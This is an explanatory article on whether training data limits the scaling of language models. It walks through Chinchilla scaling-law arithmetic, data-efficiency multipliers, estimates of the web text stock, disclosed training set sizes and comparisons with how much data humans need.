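# Training data as a limit on scaling foundation models, and the evidence for architectures that learn more per token

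## What it means to run short of data and to learn more per token

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on a broad body of text, images or other material and then put to many uses. The best known, language models, learn from text. Since the late 2010s, these models have improved largely because developers increased the size of the network, the computation spent on training it and the amount of training data together. Developers can pay for larger networks and more computation, but good human writing is harder to buy in bulk because people produce it at their own pace. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether data is becoming the limiting input, and whether another network design could learn more from each piece of text than the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

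### From text to loss

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; an English token averages about three quarters of a word. A standard transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, using each layer once. Within a layer, a step called attention adds some information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a feed-forward block then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network uses each token's list to compute a probability for every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm called the optimiser slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside its layers, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This happens at every position of every document, and nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the next token.

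Loss is the average error of these predictions on text held out of training. It is calculated as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. An epoch is one full pass over a dataset during training, and the dataset's unique tokens are its tokens counted once, however many epochs the training lasts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. For a transformer with N parameters trained on D tokens, this is roughly 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token.

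### The scaling law

In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. To the losses of these models Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that most later work on the subject takes as its starting point:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which no amount of data or computation can reduce because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a network of finite size, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. A and B set how large the two penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

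In terms of the formula, a developer runs short of data when compute keeps growing but the stock of text does not. The developer can enlarge the network until the second term is negligible, but the third term stays the same, so a larger model can make up for only a limited amount of missing text. Repeating the text helps, but less than adding the same amount of new text would. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) classify training runs as compute-bound, data-bound or model-bound, according to which resource limits the result. A run can be model-bound however much text is available, because the loss of a network of fixed size cannot fall below E + A/N^α.

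A developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against data, because compute is about 6ND and doubling the size of the network therefore halves the number of tokens. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero along that trade-off gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which means that the two penalties, each weighted by its exponent, are equal at the best split. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split by three methods, all of which led to roughly the same rule. Under this compute-optimal rule, size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

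The rule proposed by Hoffmann and colleagues overturned earlier practice. According to an influential analysis from 2020, a tenfold increase in compute should go into a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens, and most of the largest models of the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test of academic subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. This better use of compute requires more text, however. They estimated that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters needs 216 trillion.

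In practice, developers train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. The 20-token rule minimises training compute alone, but a model in use also needs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) counts both. It finds that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects it to process two trillion tokens over its lifetime, can save 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead. Training beyond the compute-optimal amount for a model's size is called overtraining, and it has become normal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists Meta's Llama 3-70B of 2024 at 214 tokens per parameter in its table *training tokens per parameter*. In August 2025 its *Open-weight models* reported that the ratio among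 models with downloadable weights had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent ones stood at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Overtraining uses more text to reduce the compute needed to run a model, which makes sense only while text is plentiful.

### The data multiplier

Data efficiency means how little data a model needs to reach a given performance. The usual way to put a number on an improvement is the data multiplier: the tokens a baseline needs divided by the tokens the new method needs to reach the same score. If the new method reaches loss L* from D tokens, one solves the baseline's own formula for the amount D′ that would have brought the baseline to L*:

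D′ = [B / (L* − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β), and the multiplier is D′/D.

The 2022 constants, which later refits changed, give a rough sense of the sizes involved: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, which with E makes a loss of about 1.94. If a new method doubled data efficiency, training on 1.4 trillion tokens would give the same loss as training on 2.8 trillion does now. The data penalty would shrink by a factor of 2^0.28, or about 18%, to 0.134. Total loss would fall by 0.029, only about 1.5%, and the typical probability of the right next token would rise from 14.4% to 14.8%.

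Doubling data efficiency barely lowers the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, attributes this to the small exponents in scaling laws, which mean that even a large increase in a resource reduces the loss only modestly. For this reason, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) calls direct comparisons of losses misleading and converts losses into amounts of data.

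The conversion magnifies errors in the loss as much as it magnifies real progress. At Chinchilla's scale and with the 2022 constants, a loss difference of 0.01 corresponds to a multiplier of 1.25, and a difference of 0.02 to 1.6. Careless settings alone can produce differences of that size. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retested several optimisers whose inventors had claimed they trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard optimiser. Many of the earlier comparisons had used a baseline recipe inherited from GPT-3. Changing only its learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) made a 100-million-parameter baseline train about twice as fast. Once Wen and colleagues had tuned every optimiser with equal care, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about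 1.1 times.

In one of their illustrations, better settings for the warm-up period and batch size lowered AdamW's loss on a small model from 3.298 to 3.263. Under the 2022 constants, that gap of 0.035 corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.14 for a model trained on 2.6 billion tokens. At 1.4 trillion tokens, the same gap would correspond to a multiplier of about 2.4, because so little of the data penalty is left. The multiplier is also less reliable if the new method reaches a lower loss than any baseline run in the experiment. D′ then lies beyond the largest dataset used to train the baseline, so the multiplier rests on extrapolation, as *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) warns.

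### A constant gain and a better exponent

A data-efficiency multiplier of 2 at a billion tokens may not hold at ten trillion. It does hold if the new method lowers B and leaves E and β unchanged. In that case, the multiplier at every dataset size is the ratio of the old B to the new B, raised to the power 1/β (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-training under infinite compute*). Lowering B from 410.7 to about 338, for example, would double data efficiency at every dataset size.

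Raising β would help far more. If a method matches the baseline at one billion tokens but has an exponent of 0.35 instead of 0.28, its multiplier is the number of tokens divided by one billion, raised to the power 0.35/0.28 − 1, or one quarter. The multiplier is 3.2 at 100 billion tokens and 10 at ten trillion, and it keeps rising with more data. Such a method would change the outlook for data, whereas a constant gain of 2 would only postpone a shortage by one doubling.

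Nobody has a well-established example of a method that improves the learning curve's exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported that better architectures shifted the curve down without clearly improving its exponent, and it identified nothing that did change the exponent. Fits to published language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) suggest that changing exponents contributed very little to past progress. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) treats the exponents as fixed and urges researchers to study the coefficients. This evidence covers only methods already tried, and exponents are hard to measure. Kim and colleagues, for instance, found nearly equal exponents (0.23 to 0.24) for the three training recipes they compared, but each estimate rests on only four dataset sizes, none above 1.6 billion tokens. A gain can also fade with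 scale, as the gains from the optimisers did.

### What the refits changed

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered about 245 of the original data points from the positions and colours in a figure in the 2022 paper. They refitted the same formula and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original team had averaged the fitting error over data points instead of summing it, which made the fitting program stop too early, as a member of that team confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print made the published formula even less accurate.

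Under the balance condition, the weighted data and size penalties are equal at the optimum. With the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's weighted data penalty is 0.046 and its weighted size penalty is 0.028, so the formula implied that Chinchilla had far too little data and that its optimum was about 70 tokens per parameter. With the refitted constants, both penalties are about 0.028, so 20 tokens per parameter is optimal. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the ratio of 20 also holds despite an ambiguity of up to 15% in how the 2022 paper counted parameters.

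How much data efficiency a given difference in loss represents is much less settled. Under the refit, doubling data efficiency lowers Chinchilla's loss by about 0.9%, compared with 1.5% under the old constants. A loss gap of 0.01 corresponds to a data-efficiency multiplier of nearly 1.5, up from 1.25. Fitting to other datasets or ranges of models changes β even more.

| Fit | Training runs behind it | β | Fall in the data penalty when data doubles |
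|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Over 400 models, up to 16 billion parameters | 0.28 | 18% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 240 of the same runs | 0.37 | 22% |
| Sardana and colleagues | Own runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter | 0.13 | 9% |
| Sardana and colleagues | All their runs, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter | 0.24 | 15% |
| Qin and colleagues | Models of 14 to 600 million parameters | 0.44 | 26% |

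Each value of β was fitted together with its own E and B, so the values shouldn't be compared as if they measured one constant. Within the range of an experiment, E and B can compensate for a difference in β, but outside that range they may not. In an example from *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving E out of the fit, as some studies have done, changed the size exponent by nearly a factor of two. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When these fits were extrapolated to 300 times the largest run's compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure fails to find the best fit, so better fitting would narrow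 it.

The formula may also have the wrong shape. It adds the two penalties, so the value of extra data cannot depend on the size of the model. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that it does, because increasing size and data together lowered loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power k, which allows for this interaction with one extra constant. On their own runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. The old formula was wrong mostly where data was very scarce or very abundant for the model's size. Its errors there reached several percent of the loss, which is more than the whole effect of doubling data efficiency in the worked example. A multiplier therefore seems most trustworthy when the baseline's curve runs through measured points close by, while one read off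 a distant extrapolation is better treated as a rough guess.

### What a comparison holds equal

Even with a perfect curve, the answer depends on what the experimenters held fixed. Many studies give the two models the same number of parameters and the same tokens. This is a fair test of learning from limited text, but one model may do far more arithmetic on each token. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. At equal parameters and data, repeating all the layers generally gave the lowest loss. When training compute was the constraint, repeating only the middle layers reduced loss more for the compute used. Letting each repetition adjust the shared weights slightly also lowered the loss of a 300-million-parameter model, while adding at most 4.3% to its parameters. An ordinary transformer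 of twice the depth, with 51% more parameters, reached a still lower loss for about the same training compute.

Comparing methods at equal training compute suits a developer with a fixed compute budget and plenty of text. If two methods use the same compute per token and the models are the same size, the data multiplier equals the saving in compute, but otherwise the two can differ. For example, a method that needs half the tokens but twice the operations on each uses the same total compute. A developer with text to spare has no reason to adopt it, but for one who has run out, it has the same effect as doubling the supply of text.

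Kim and colleagues take that second developer's position to its limit by assuming unlimited compute. They fix the dataset, train models of several sizes with settings tuned for each, and fit a curve to the losses. They then compare methods by the loss that the curve approaches as model size goes to infinity. This isolates what a method can extract from the data, but the loss being compared is an extrapolation that no one can check by training a model.

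Data efficiency is also separate from parameter efficiency, which is how few stored parameters a model needs for a given performance, and from how little compute the model takes to run. Looping saves parameters, but in its ordinary form it slows text generation in proportion to the number of loops. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models can save data, but they must all run unless the developer trains a smaller model to imitate the group. Overtraining uses extra text to produce a model that takes less compute to run. Even the parameter count can be ambiguous. In a mixture of experts, each token uses only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2, a Chinese model of this kind from July 2025, had 15.5 training tokens for each parameter it stores and 484 for each parameter it uses on a given token. It therefore falls short of the Chinchilla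 ratio if all stored parameters are counted, but is overtrained by a factor of 24 if only those used on each token are.

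## Estimates of how much text exists and how fast it is being used

The most cited estimate of the supply of text comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the stock of public, human-written text useful for training at about 300 trillion tokens. They predicted that the largest training sets would match that stock between 2026 and 2032. That window has now opened, so the prediction can be compared with the training sets that developers have disclosed.

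### Counting the text on the web

Nobody has a list of all web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues used Google's search index as a stand-in for the public web. They took 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew, looked up how many results Google reported for each, and calculated how large the index must be to produce that many. For example, if a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied from word to word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

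The other quantities come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Combining the central values gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that draws each quantity from its range of plausible values gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that uncertainty comes from the number of pages.

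The result lies between two other figures. Common Crawl covers about 75 billion distinct addresses, which hold 130 trillion tokens, and the indexed web must be at least that large. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from the statistics of large platforms that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Extending this estimate to earlier years in proportion to the number of internet users gives a total of 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes text behind logins, so it is an upper bound on what a search engine can reach.

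### From raw text to usable text

Much web text does not improve a model or makes it worse. Villalobos and colleagues assumed, based on other researchers' experiments with pruning web corpora, that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text. They then multiplied the usable amount by a factor of up to five, because a model can benefit from training on the same text several times. If 20% of the text is usable and repetition triples its effective size, 510 trillion raw tokens become 306 trillion effective ones. The published estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

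The 300 trillion figure therefore allows for training on the same text more than once. The amount of unique text is closer to 100 trillion tokens, which is the figure to compare with a developer's count of unique tokens.

An earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that about half of a good training set had to come from books, papers and other curated sources, which put the stock at about 10 trillion tokens. The web hardly changed over the next two years, but the estimate rose because researchers revised their views of what a model can learn from. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text could do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for repetition raised it another two to five times.

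### The projected date

Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock of text to grow by 0% to 10% a year. The evidence conflicts, since the number of internet users is rising by a few percent a year while Google's index has stayed roughly the same size for a decade. The typical training set grew much faster, by a factor of 2.4 a year across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The largest in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens.

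They combined this trend, in equal parts, with a projection based on compute. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with compute C calls for a dataset of size

D = √(20C/6)

The combined projection of training data use reaches the stock of available text in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A training run that used all of the text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, and the formula gives 408 trillion tokens for a run of that size. That is more than the headline stock of 300 trillion, but the paper's charts show the stock near 400 trillion when projected use reaches it.

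Errors in estimates of the text stock have little effect on the projected date when demand will exceed it. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock delays that date by less than ten months.

Overtraining brings the date forward. A developer who trains on five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, at the same compute, needs √5 or about 2.2 times as much text, which moves the date to 2027. A hundred times the optimal ratio requires ten times as much text and moves the date to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues considered even the hundredfold case possible. In their model of a developer's profits, overtraining that heavily is profitable if customers respond strongly to price and quality.

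### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely publish the size of the training sets behind their flagship models, so a check has to rely mostly on models with downloadable weights. Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes runs to August 2025, and developers' technical reports cover the period since. The largest figure a developer has disclosed in these sources is still 36 trillion tokens, for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for the larger of its two models. NVIDIA used 25 trillion tokens for the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) but only 20 trillion for the much larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

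These totals overstate how much human text the developers used. Reflection's total of 23.8 trillion tokens came from 13.7 trillion unique tokens, each used 1.73 times on average (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Many totals also include text that other models wrote. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), one collection of programming data contributes 180 billion tokens of actual code and 413 billion synthetic tokens. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. According to *Motif 3* (2026), that model's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other common tokenizers.

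| Model | Published | Training tokens (trillions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 30 | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | Epoch AI |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | 25 | *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 20 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
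| German-English model, first phase | July 2026 | 23 | *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | *Motif 3* |
| Beam | November 2026 | 23.8 | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

If the largest training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. The largest disclosed sets were above that projection in 2025 and well below it in 2026. They are even further below the 3.7-fold annual growth that Epoch AI's own table gives for language datasets. At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have grown to about 200 trillion by the spring of 2026. The table has one entry of 150 trillion, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but Epoch AI appears to have inferred it from the model's compute.

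This evidence does not support the claim, which Fortune (2025) attributed to Elon Musk, that AI companies had already run out of human-made training data in 2024. Reflection's unique tokens are about a seventh of the estimated 100 trillion. The scenario in which heavy overtraining uses up the stock in 2025 also did not happen, at least among developers who publish their figures.

The main weakness of this check is that the developers who disclose their data have less compute than those who don't. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, about fifty times as much. If all of that compute had gone into one pass of compute-optimal training, the formula gives 41 trillion tokens. With Llama 3-70B's degree of overtraining, it gives about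 130 trillion. Some of the compute may have gone into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score, and that would lower both numbers.

Compute is growing roughly on schedule. Epoch AI finds that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would come a little under three years after Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. A crossing in 2028 is therefore still possible at the closed laboratories. The open developers' figures have stayed roughly flat for about a year and a half and, on their own, do not suggest a crossing.

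### What high quality means in practice

One reason for the plateau may be that developers draw on a smaller pool than Google's index. Common Crawl is the usual starting point, and if 10% to 40% of its 130 trillion tokens are usable, it yields 13 to 52 trillion. Every total in the table is below 52 trillion. Developers' training sets also overlap. For example, about 70% of the training data for Motif 3 comes from collections that NVIDIA released for its Nemotron models.

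How much of Common Crawl is usable depends on what counts as quality, which has no standard measure. Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another if training on it gives a better model at about the same size. Developers cannot test billions of pages that way, so they train a small classifier to predict which pages will help. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project in which developers had a large language model grade a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a smaller model on those grades. Pipelines like this one count a page as high quality if it resembles teaching material.

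Quality classifiers can reject useful pages. *GLM-5* (2026) describes an additional classifier, built on Wikipedia entries, that recovers rare facts from pages that had scored medium to low. NVIDIA grades its web text by quality and changes the mixture during training. It trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on a broad selection for the first 15 trillion tokens and a higher-quality selection for the last 5 trillion.

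*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) notes that even light filtering and deduplication cut one well-known open corpus from 1.21 trillion tokens to 627 billion. In the stock estimate, lowering the usable share from 40% to 10% divides the supply by four, so the number of good tokens on the web depends partly on the quality threshold chosen.

Developers can also choose to repeat their best text instead of adding lower-quality text. Reflection had 5.5 trillion unique tokens of English web text and trained on them one and a half times. Good text may have run out, or repeating it may have been more useful than adding mediocre text, and token counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

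### What shrinks the stock

The estimate counts all public text as available, but website owners increasingly object. They can ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay away through a file called robots.txt. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited the sites behind C4, a widely used web corpus. It found that within about a year, new restrictions had closed off roughly 5% of C4's tokens and 28% of the tokens from its most actively maintained sources. If C4 is typical, blocking removes good text faster than text in general. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

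Some owners prefer to sell access. Google agreed in early 2024 to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Reddit contains about 600 billion tokens of text. At the same price per token, 100 trillion tokens would cost about $10 billion a year. Few companies besides the richest could afford that.

Court rulings also affect how much text developers can use. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books, including printed ones it had bought and scanned, but could not build a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic then settled with authors and publishers for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but this one gave developers a reason to buy and scan printed books.

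Machine-written pages also reduce the stock by making human text harder to find. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, close to Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. Only some of this output ends up on public pages, and nobody knows how much. DeepSeek's developers filter out mass-produced and templated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, the gradual loss of variety in models that train on other models' output. GLM-5's developers describe a similar filter for at least part of their corpus. If machine-written pages account for most of the web's recent growth, the human stock is growing at a rate near the bottom of the assumed range of 0% to 10%, or not at all.

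### What enlarges it

Old books are free of machine-written text. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) describes a firm that offers AI laboratories books printed before 2022 in lots of a thousand to a million. *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models* (Landymore, 2026) reports that buyers destroy the books after copying their contents, even when few other copies exist.

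Books can improve the quality of a corpus, but they cannot supply several more years of growth. A typical book in one training collection that Villalobos and colleagues examined has about 590,000 characters, or about 140,000 tokens. A million books of that length would add 0.14 trillion tokens, less than half a percent of DeepSeek-V4's training set. Google counted about 130 million distinct books in 2010, which at that length would total about 18 trillion tokens.

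Developers are also getting more text from documents that ordinary web pipelines handled badly. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA added filtered text from PDF files and increased that text's share of the data in the final phase of training. DeepSeek gave priority to scientific papers and technical reports. The supply of new code is growing comparatively slowly. NVIDIA's latest refresh from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, added 173 billion tokens.

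Speech is a larger source. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year. Speech carries at most four or five tokens per second, so transcribing a year's uploads would yield no more than 4 to 5 trillion tokens. In practice it would yield much less, because many videos contain little speech and much of the speech is trivial. Ten years of uploads might match one of today's larger training sets. Including the images gives far higher totals, but these depend on how many tokens of text an image is equivalent to.

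By far the largest reserve of text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging applications hold about as many again. Using all of it would delay the point at which demand for training text exceeds supply by only about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will use it on a large scale, because doing so would violate users' privacy, much of the text is probably of poor quality, and it belongs to several competing companies. Divided ownership is less of an obstacle for a company that owns a platform, which could use text that its competitors cannot.

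### Where the limit arrives earlier

The amount of text available varies widely by language. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, against 49% for English. If the same share held for the 510 trillion raw tokens, there would be about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese, of which a developer could use between 0.7 and 2.7 trillion. Much Chinese writing is on WeChat, a messaging service, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, neither of which shares its data with outside developers. Publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their books. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare.

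The 1.3% share of the web that is in Chinese is probably a poor guide to how much Chinese text exists. Estimates of a language's share of the web differ widely, and Villalobos and colleagues collected estimates for English that run from about 20% to 59%. One filtered open corpus contains a trillion English tokens and 120 billion Chinese ones, a ratio of about eight to one, while the web shares would suggest almost forty to one. Chinese developers have assembled large training sets despite the shortage, and those of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 are the two largest in the table. These models train on many languages, and much of what a model learns from English also helps it in Chinese, but English text cannot replace knowledge that people have written down only in Chinese.

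Smaller languages ran short of public training text long ago. *Arkios* (2026), an English-Nepali model with a billion parameters, was trained on 150 billion tokens, but its developers could practically obtain only 4.18 billion tokens of public Nepali text. They had to repeat the Nepali text while using only a fraction of the available English. They call the Nepali supply the binding constraint and expect a larger model trained on the same text to improve mainly in English.

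### Whether more of the same text would help

Progress can continue after training sets match the stock of text, because developers can still enlarge the model while the data stays fixed. Villalobos and colleagues used the refitted scaling law to estimate that doing so with 300 trillion tokens could bring gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training. These gains would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. The researchers expected progress to continue at a falling rate for three to six years before levelling off.

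The value of the remaining text is just as uncertain. Going from 30 trillion to 300 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.012 under the refitted constants and by 0.033 under the original 2022 constants. Both numbers are extrapolated far beyond the data used to fit the constants, and neither translates directly into what a model can do.

Developers use the best text they can reach first, so most of what remains on the open web is text that their filters have already rejected. The formula also ignores this difference in quality, counting a token from a rejected page the same as a token from a textbook. Measuring the value of the rejected text requires training models on it and comparing them with models trained repeatedly on the better text.

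## How much less data people need

How soon training text runs out depends on how much of it models need, and people learn a language from far less. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, built an argument on this difference in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He thinks models have improved mostly because developers gave them more and better data, and much less because they learn more from each example. He has also examined this claim in an experiment with Han. If people learn far more from each word than models do, a much better way of learning must be possible.

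### Words heard and tokens read

Patel assumes a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to roughly 200 million words by adulthood. The most capable models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a millionfold.

That is at the high end of what the disclosed figures support. Two hundred million words are about 270 million tokens, and the largest disclosed training set, Qwen3's, has 36 trillion, about 130,000 times as many. But Patel may be overestimating how many words people take in. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses a range of 2 to 7 million words a year for children, including overheard speech. Eighteen years at that rate would put the ratio between about 210,000 and 750,000, not counting reading.

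A bigger weakness of the comparison is that people and language models learn different things. Comparing data efficiency requires equal performance, but a large model learns dozens of languages and more law, medicine and programming than any one person knows. Part of the ratio therefore reflects how much the model learns rather than how slowly it learns. Loss cannot serve as a common measure either, because people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token.

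Patel's examples of single skills are a fairer comparison. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their driving systems, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience. People learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not yet produced robots that can handle complex, open-ended tasks. A student may work through a textbook problem once or twice, but in a common form of reinforcement learning a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

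### Evolution, the senses and the prompt

Evolution shaped the brain, so a newborn may already have had the equivalent of pre-training, while a model starts with random parameters and has to catch up. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold learned parameters. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the largest models take up terabytes. (Storing each of the genome's three billion letters in two bits would take only about 0.75 gigabytes.) He thinks evolution found something more like good training settings and a good loss function, and each person still has to learn the parameters.

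This reply is right about storage, but a small amount of information can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. The program that defines a transformer takes up only kilobytes, yet it greatly affects what a network learns. Much of the human advantage may well come from a better design that evolution produced. The advantage would then still be evidence that a better design exists, though evolution took so long to produce it that it may be hard to find.

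Patel also points out that models still learn inefficiently after general training, which should have made up for the head start that evolution gives people. AI developers pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples, grading rules and explanations, whereas an educated adult can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

Another objection is that people learn from much more than words. Patel estimates that counting everything a person sees, hears and feels would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the gap with Qwen3 shrinks from 130,000-fold to 360-fold. He answers that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than his 200 million words. These cases make it unlikely that any one sense is essential, but they don't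 show how much sensory experience as a whole contributes, because a blind person still hears, touches and moves about.

Given a few examples in its prompt, a trained model can often do a new task without any change to its parameters, and by that measure it may need no more examples than a person. But large models gain this ability only after reading far more than a person ever does. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) considered testing small models by prompting alone and concluded that models trained on so little data do not learn reliably from a prompt. It cites earlier work in which the attention circuits responsible appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 9 to 19 times a person's 270 million. A model also loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless a developer trains the model on it.

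### What a larger model could save

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain is larger than any current model if each synapse counts as a parameter. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and the largest models have about 5 trillion parameters. The scaling law from 2022 gives an upper limit on how much data the extra size could save.

At the compute-optimal split between size and data, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty. The loss above the irreducible E is therefore (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size penalty. It can reach the same loss with a data penalty as large as that whole sum, so if it needs D∞ tokens,

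B/D∞^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β, which gives D/D∞ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The maximum saving in data is about 8.5-fold with the 2022 constants, about 7-fold with the 2024 refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, and roughly 10-fold according to Patel. This limit is the same for small and large datasets because A, B, E and D all cancel. A model 20 times larger than the compute-optimal one (100 trillion parameters instead of 5 trillion) would get a little over half of the maximum saving and need about a quarter of the data.

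The maximum data saving from a larger model is higher for overtrained models, because their size penalty is large compared with their data penalty. For Llama 3-70B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, infinite size would reduce the data needed by a factor of 12 under the 2022 constants and 36 under the refit. Even a 36-fold reduction would leave more than 400 billion tokens, about 1,500 times what a person takes in.

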